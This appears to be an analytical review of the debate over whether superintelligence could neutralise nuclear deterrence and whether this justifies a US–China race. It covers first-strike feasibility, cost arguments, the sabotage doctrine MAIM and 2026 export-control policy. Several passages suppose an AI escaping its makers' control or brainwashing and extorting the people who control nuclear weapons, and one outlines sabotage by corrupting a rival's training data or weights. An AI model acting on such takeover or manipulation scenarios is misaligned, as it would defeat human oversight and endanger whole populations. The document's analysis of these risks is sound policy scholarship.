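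### Fearon's reply

Fearon, who cites Aschenbrenner, doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate a first strike's chance of success. The attack would consist of thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and people. Nobody could test these steps together against the real target, unlike the parts of a national air traffic system, which is also complex but runs every day. Automating the human tasks would only add more hardware and software that might fail. AGI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on assumptions about forces that the enemy hides, and the attacker would have little way of checking them.

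Defenders can add to this uncertainty by building decoys and making some choices at random. Fearon writes that if a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private, AGI cannot predict the choice because it lacks the necessary information about the toss. A commander could choose a launcher's next hiding place the same way.

Fearon recommends isolating nuclear command systems from outside networks much more strictly to protect them from hacking. Some links must use radio, but he expects strong encryption and randomised code tables on paper to protect them. A successful hack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either. Lalwani points out that British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may order the commander to retaliate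 if Britain has been destroyed.

Even perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences. Fearon adds that a state could smuggle weapons into a rival's territory in advance. He grants that AGI might detect such attempts, but doubts it could guarantee success against a determined enemy.

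Fearon concedes that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's nuclear forces if their owner did nothing in response. He also admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or extort the people who control the weapons, though he thinks such an AI would create even bigger problems.

Superintelligence might also estimate the chances of success far better than human planners, but a political leader would have to trust that estimate with no test to confirm it and with the leader's own cities at risk. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept without question an AI system's claim to have located all of China's nuclear weapons.

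### Limits on computation

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. To find a hidden nuclear force, an attacker must combine data from many sensors and tell real weapons from decoys or noise. According to Fearon's summary of the book, Geist uses theoretical computer science to argue that this problem may be computationally intractable. He argues that the attacker lacks so much information, and the problem is so complex, that even a quantum computer might not solve it.

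Winter-Levy says he might not go that far. Proofs of intractability usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and computers often find good approximate solutions to such problems, such as when planning delivery routes. An approximate solution might locate most of a rival's launchers but is less likely to locate all of them, especially if the rival arranges its decoys to make the problem as hard as possible.

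AI could also help with that deception. The Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that a state could insert fake images into a rival's satellite feeds or use underwater drones that imitate a missile submarine. If both sides had similar AI, better deception might offset much of the gain from better sensors. Aschenbrenner's scenario is harder for the defender because only the attacker would have superintelligence.

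### Whether cheap engineering could favour the attacker

Pimpale (2026) makes the best case for Aschenbrenner's side in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale agrees that a disarming first strike has been nearly impossible, but he attributes this to cost rather than physics. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar the other side spends on weapons. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender would lose a spending race. If AI reduced the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million per missile, the defender would spend ten cents for each dollar the rival spent. The rival could then no longer protect its deterrent by building more missiles.

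Pimpale expects similar savings on everything else a first strike needs. The leader could afford satellites that search the oceans, underwater drones that follow submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, all at the same time. A rival without comparable AI would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

Pimpale's figures do not quite support the reversal. His starting price of $10 million for an interceptor is realistic, since a THAAD costs about that much. But a fall to $100,000 would be a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

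Even a tenfold cost reduction requires large savings in manufacturing. Research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending at the two rocket companies Pimpale examines, so if AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale gives reasons to expect further savings. For example, a star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

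Another problem with interceptors in orbit is that most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth when a missile takes off. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile. At $100,000 each, 1,600 interceptors would cost $160 million. If a rival launched many missiles at once from one place, the United States might have to spend about that much again for each extra missile. The price of an interceptor would have to fall to roughly $600 to match Pimpale's $1 million missile. Interceptors that strike later in the flight avoid this problem but have to tell warheads from decoys.

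The cost argument is more persuasive for submarines, which cost billions of dollars each. A leader with cheap underwater drones could afford to send many after each submarine. The rival could respond with drones that imitate submarines, but it might not be able to build them as cheaply as the leader builds its own drones.

### Whether a deterrent only buys time

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that a first strike would probably be too uncertain to attempt, but argues that a deterrent only gives its owner time. A country with advanced AI could use that time to build new and better-protected weapons, while a country without it would fall further behind until its deterrent failed or its government collapsed. The leading country could speed this up by making a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war.

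The essay expects China to keep its deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could respond to each new threat. Russia has a huge arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay expects it to become obsolete and perhaps to collapse as the Soviet Union did. Smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to overcome, since they have fewer warheads and depend more on other countries.

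These conclusions help Aschenbrenner less than they seem to, because China is the rival he worries about most. The prediction about Russia also fits poorly with Fearon's example of North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, according to Winter-Levy, yet they have little ability to coerce it. North Korea's deterrent has held despite the country's poverty, so the essay's argument depends on new technology that can defeat nuclear weapons.

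### How fast a rival could adapt

Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect nuclear deterrence to survive, though they are less sure of this if AI advances very quickly. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. Pimpale's argument implies that it also matters whether those states can afford to adapt.

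The defender has the easier task because it only has to leave the attacker in doubt about whether a strike would succeed. Many ways of doing this are cheap and need no advanced AI, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster. Defensive measures also carry risks. Faster launchers have more accidents, and a state that fears losing contact with its forces may let junior officers order a launch.

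The leader could still advance faster than the defender could adapt. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. If superintelligence made weapons research ten times as fast, as Aschenbrenner expects, the leader could make 20 years of progress in two. Nuclear powers also do not always adapt quickly. At times between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow straits. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but even then the United States never came close to being able to disarm it.

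A rival's chance to adapt also depends on whether it notices the new capability. It would notice thousands of interceptors or a network of ocean sensors, which would take years to build, but it might not notice better software for analysing data that the United States already collects. Such software would be most dangerous to launchers on trucks, which satellites already photograph. A rival that waited for evidence of a breakthrough might respond too late.

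## Whether the claim justifies a race, and how it shaped US–China policy

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to race China to superintelligence because he thinks no treaty would hold and only a long lead would leave time to build the technology safely. This advice does not follow from his military claim alone. Some of his critics agree that superintelligence would bring military dominance but still conclude that a race would be a disaster.

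### Why Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty fanciful. He argues that governments will take the dangers of superintelligence seriously only once they understand its power, and by then each will also fear falling permanently behind. Either side could gain a huge advantage through "breakout", a secret crash programme in breach of the treaty. Fear of the other side cheating would tempt both to cheat.

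Aschenbrenner explains in a footnote why nuclear arms control does not reassure him. The agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so a cheater who built more would have gained little. If a treaty cuts both sides to almost nothing, or covers a technology that is changing fast, a little cheating can bring overwhelming superiority. He cites the naval limits agreed in Washington after the First World War as an example of disarmament that reduced stability.

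This argument relies on the claim that a lead of months could be decisive. If a cheater needed years to turn better AI into weapons, the other side would have time to discover the breach and restart its own programme. Aschenbrenner also expects the largest computing cluster to need 100 gigawatts of power, which makes a hidden programme less plausible. But a government might be able to quietly switch existing commercial data centres to AI research, so inspectors would need to know what the computers were doing as well as where they were.

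Aschenbrenner also wants a lead for the sake of safety. He expects that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have to rush through the intelligence explosion. With a two-year lead, it could pause for six months at a critical point or devote much of its computing power to keeping the new systems under control.

Once it is clear that the United States will win, Aschenbrenner would offer China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on dangerous technology. He hopes this would prevent a last-ditch attack on the American project. But the offer would come just as China realised that it was losing, when it would have most reason to attack. China would also have to trust a promise that the United States could soon break with few consequences.

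Aschenbrenner admits that the incentives to strike first would initially be "tremendous", and he sees a real chance that the contest will end amid a world war. He worries especially about Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and asks readers to imagine the Cold War in 1960 with most of the world's uranium in Berlin.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) quote Aschenbrenner's claim of a decisive military advantage and argue that if he is right, racing defeats its own purpose.

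One reason not to race is the risk of war. If superintelligence could cancel a nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their survival, and they might attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded. Better security would not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it could not keep pace by stealing the research.

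Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing either. The United States might hide its progress, but its construction sites and power use would probably reveal it. China might also hold back from war because it expected to win the race, but the race would then have to be too close to leave the safety margin that Aschenbrenner wants.

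Losing control of the AI would also be more dangerous if the military claim is true, because a system able to defeat a great power's armed forces could defeat its makers too. Loss of control would also be more likely, because a lead becomes decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, and such rapid improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control. This objection is strongest against the claim that a lead of months could be decisive. A country two years ahead could slow down, as Aschenbrenner recommends, if it knew how far ahead it was.

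Finally, whoever controlled a superintelligence would have the same decisive advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. Aschenbrenner describes how a dictator could use robotic police and soldiers to make a coup or revolt impossible, and he hopes "the wisdom of the Framers" will protect the United States. Katzke and Futerman reply that an American company or project leader could use such a system to stage a coup. A rushed, secret project would also give the public no say in who controlled it.

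### Whether restraint hands the prize to a rival

Supporters of a race reply that if the United States holds back, China will take the lead. RAND describes the two countries' choice as a possible prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off cooperating. In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), an interviewer asked Michael Kuiken about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken sits on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one.

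Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma instead, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. They score mutual restraint at 10 for each side and a race at 1 each. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their table prints these last two scores the wrong way round for the game they describe.)

With these scores, if *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%, so even weak inspections might provide enough assurance. But the result depends heavily on the score for winning alone. If that score is 9 instead of 2, restraint is better only when *p* exceeds 50%. If it is 10 or more, restraint is never the better choice.

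The disagreement is largely about what winning would be like. Katzke and Futerman rate winning barely above a mutual race because they expect the winner to risk war, an uncontrollable AI and the end of its own democracy. Kuiken's answer implies a much higher rating.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will race unless a treaty lowers the chance of China building one to below 10%.

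Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could achieve this because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is harder to believe in 2026, when the models companies sell to the public also help build their successors. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Some contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues consider traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and propose an "AI cartel" to separate military from civilian uses. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore makes a better case that a treaty would be worth having than that anyone could enforce it.

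### Sabotage or resilience instead of a race

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept much of Aschenbrenner's premise in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), including the possibility that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrents intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which does not. They also agree with him that a moratorium would fail without verification, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid.

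But *Superintelligence Strategy* rejects an American Manhattan Project. Satellites would easily spot the project's data centres, many of its top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, and China would not wait quietly for the result. The paper predicts that rivals will sabotage any project that threatens them, and it calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A rival could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or weights, then openly hack the cooling systems or power plants. As a last resort it could bomb the data centres. Burying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take three to five times as long as building normal ones.

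Aschenbrenner also expects rivals to try to disable the leader's clusters. He regards this as a danger the United States must overcome, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think such sabotage would stop any country from gaining a dominant lead. To keep this standoff stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing on what each kind of sabotage means, and letting rivals inspect projects.

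MAIM works only if a country can tell when its rival is getting close to superintelligence. Satellites can spot a new data centre, but not faster research inside an existing one. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. Spies would probably have less information, so they might warn their government too late or when the rival isn't close.

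It is also uncertain whether a government would carry out the threat. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research, and they are unsure that cyberattacks would be enough. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if it saw a rival's AI begin an intelligence explosion. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects a world in which great powers try to control AI by threatening to attack each other, and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

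RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea of resilience further in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. They propose that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down, so it does not depend on China's agreement or on threats of bombing.

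Resilience makes most sense if a lead in AI brings large but incomplete advantages, because better-protected nuclear forces and networks could then keep a country safe while it caught up. If a two-year lead brought complete dominance, such defences would only delay defeat. But a government does not know in advance which is true, and the defences would be useful even if it also raced.

### How far the argument travelled

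In the scholarly literature, Katzke and Futerman, Fearon, and Rendall and colleagues all cite Aschenbrenner, mostly to disagree with him. His influence on government is harder to trace.

The official policy advice closest to Aschenbrenner's argument is the lead recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). Five months after the essays appeared, the Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It also recommended multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon's top priority rating for their supplies. It defined AGI as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what Aschenbrenner calls superintelligence.

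The Commission's reasoning also resembles his. It argued that whichever country led in technologies with first-mover advantages would tip the balance of power in its favour, and one commissioner made a similar historical argument to Reuters (Martina and Tong, 2024, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*). But the recommendation does not mention Aschenbrenner, and neither did Kuiken when he described to Axios how he had put the idea to his colleagues. Kuiken said he had warned them that China might surprise the United States at any time.

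The Commission's chapter draws on a hearing from February 2024, before the essays came out. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also predates the essays, since Samuel Hammond called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in *Politico* in May 2023. The timing and shared language make Aschenbrenner's influence on the Commission plausible but do not establish it.

Amodei also wrote in October 2024 that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted by Katzke and Futerman). Like Aschenbrenner, he wants democracies to lead together, but "robust" superiority is a weaker goal than complete dominance over a nuclear power. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had argued in July 2024 that a democratic vision of AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. Several industry leaders voiced the idea within months of one another, so it may have had no single source.

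The race framing and the chip controls predate Aschenbrenner's essays. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Aschenbrenner praised the controls in 2024 as "incredibly prescient". Katzke and Futerman judged in December 2024 that the case for a race to superintelligence was gaining influence in American politics but had not yet significantly changed military or industrial policy. In their view, most policymakers still wanted a general technological advantage over China.

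There is better evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage affects what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advised an imaginary president. They first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

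Participants in the exercise who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage to reach an understanding with China. The exercise was not a controlled experiment, and people who already distrusted China may have been more inclined to believe in the advantage. Still, it shows how belief in the military claim could influence policy long before anyone can test it.

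### Whether China is racing

Rendall and colleagues think the United States may be in a race that China has not joined. They see little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from government support and light regulation.

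China is competing in AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites an estimate that the Chinese state put more than $150 billion into the chip industry between 2014 and early 2024. But the policies the Commission describes aim mainly at self-sufficiency and at using AI throughout the economy, as in the "AI+" initiative of 2024. The Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that Chinese factories generate industrial data as they adopt AI, and that open models let them do so with less computing power. It concludes that limits on chips for training might not stop China from gaining an advantage this way. This contest differs from a race to superintelligence, but it could matter greatly to Aschenbrenner's argument, which depends on robots and factories to turn better AI into weapons.

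Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report headlined "China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Public silence is also weak evidence, because a government planning a secret project would not announce it.

Aschenbrenner's argument does not require China to be racing already. He wrote in 2024 that the Chinese leadership had yet to "wake up" to AGI and would make an extraordinary effort once it did. That could still happen, but the prediction is hard to disprove, because he can read any lack of effort as a sign that China has not woken up yet. Rendall and colleagues add that American talk of a race could provoke China into joining one.

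### American policy in 2026

Rendall and colleagues report that President Donald Trump has adopted the language of a race, proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They add that his administration has nevertheless loosened export controls several times, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world militarily would have little reason to let its rival buy chips that would help it catch up.

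Since 19 November 2026, the United States has also required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. *The Business Times* reported that one of them, Moonshot, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If other laboratories suffer similar delays, the American lead could grow.

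The heads of the leading AI companies have begun to ask for a slower pace. Amodei called for one in September 2026, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported him. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would let the government block risky training and require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helped build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Trump said in early November that he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

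Amodei's waiting period would put into practice Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of a lead for safety. With a six-month lead, the United States would have time for one such wait, or perhaps two. If every new generation of models required another wait, the lead would run out unless China also slowed down or the chip controls held China back.
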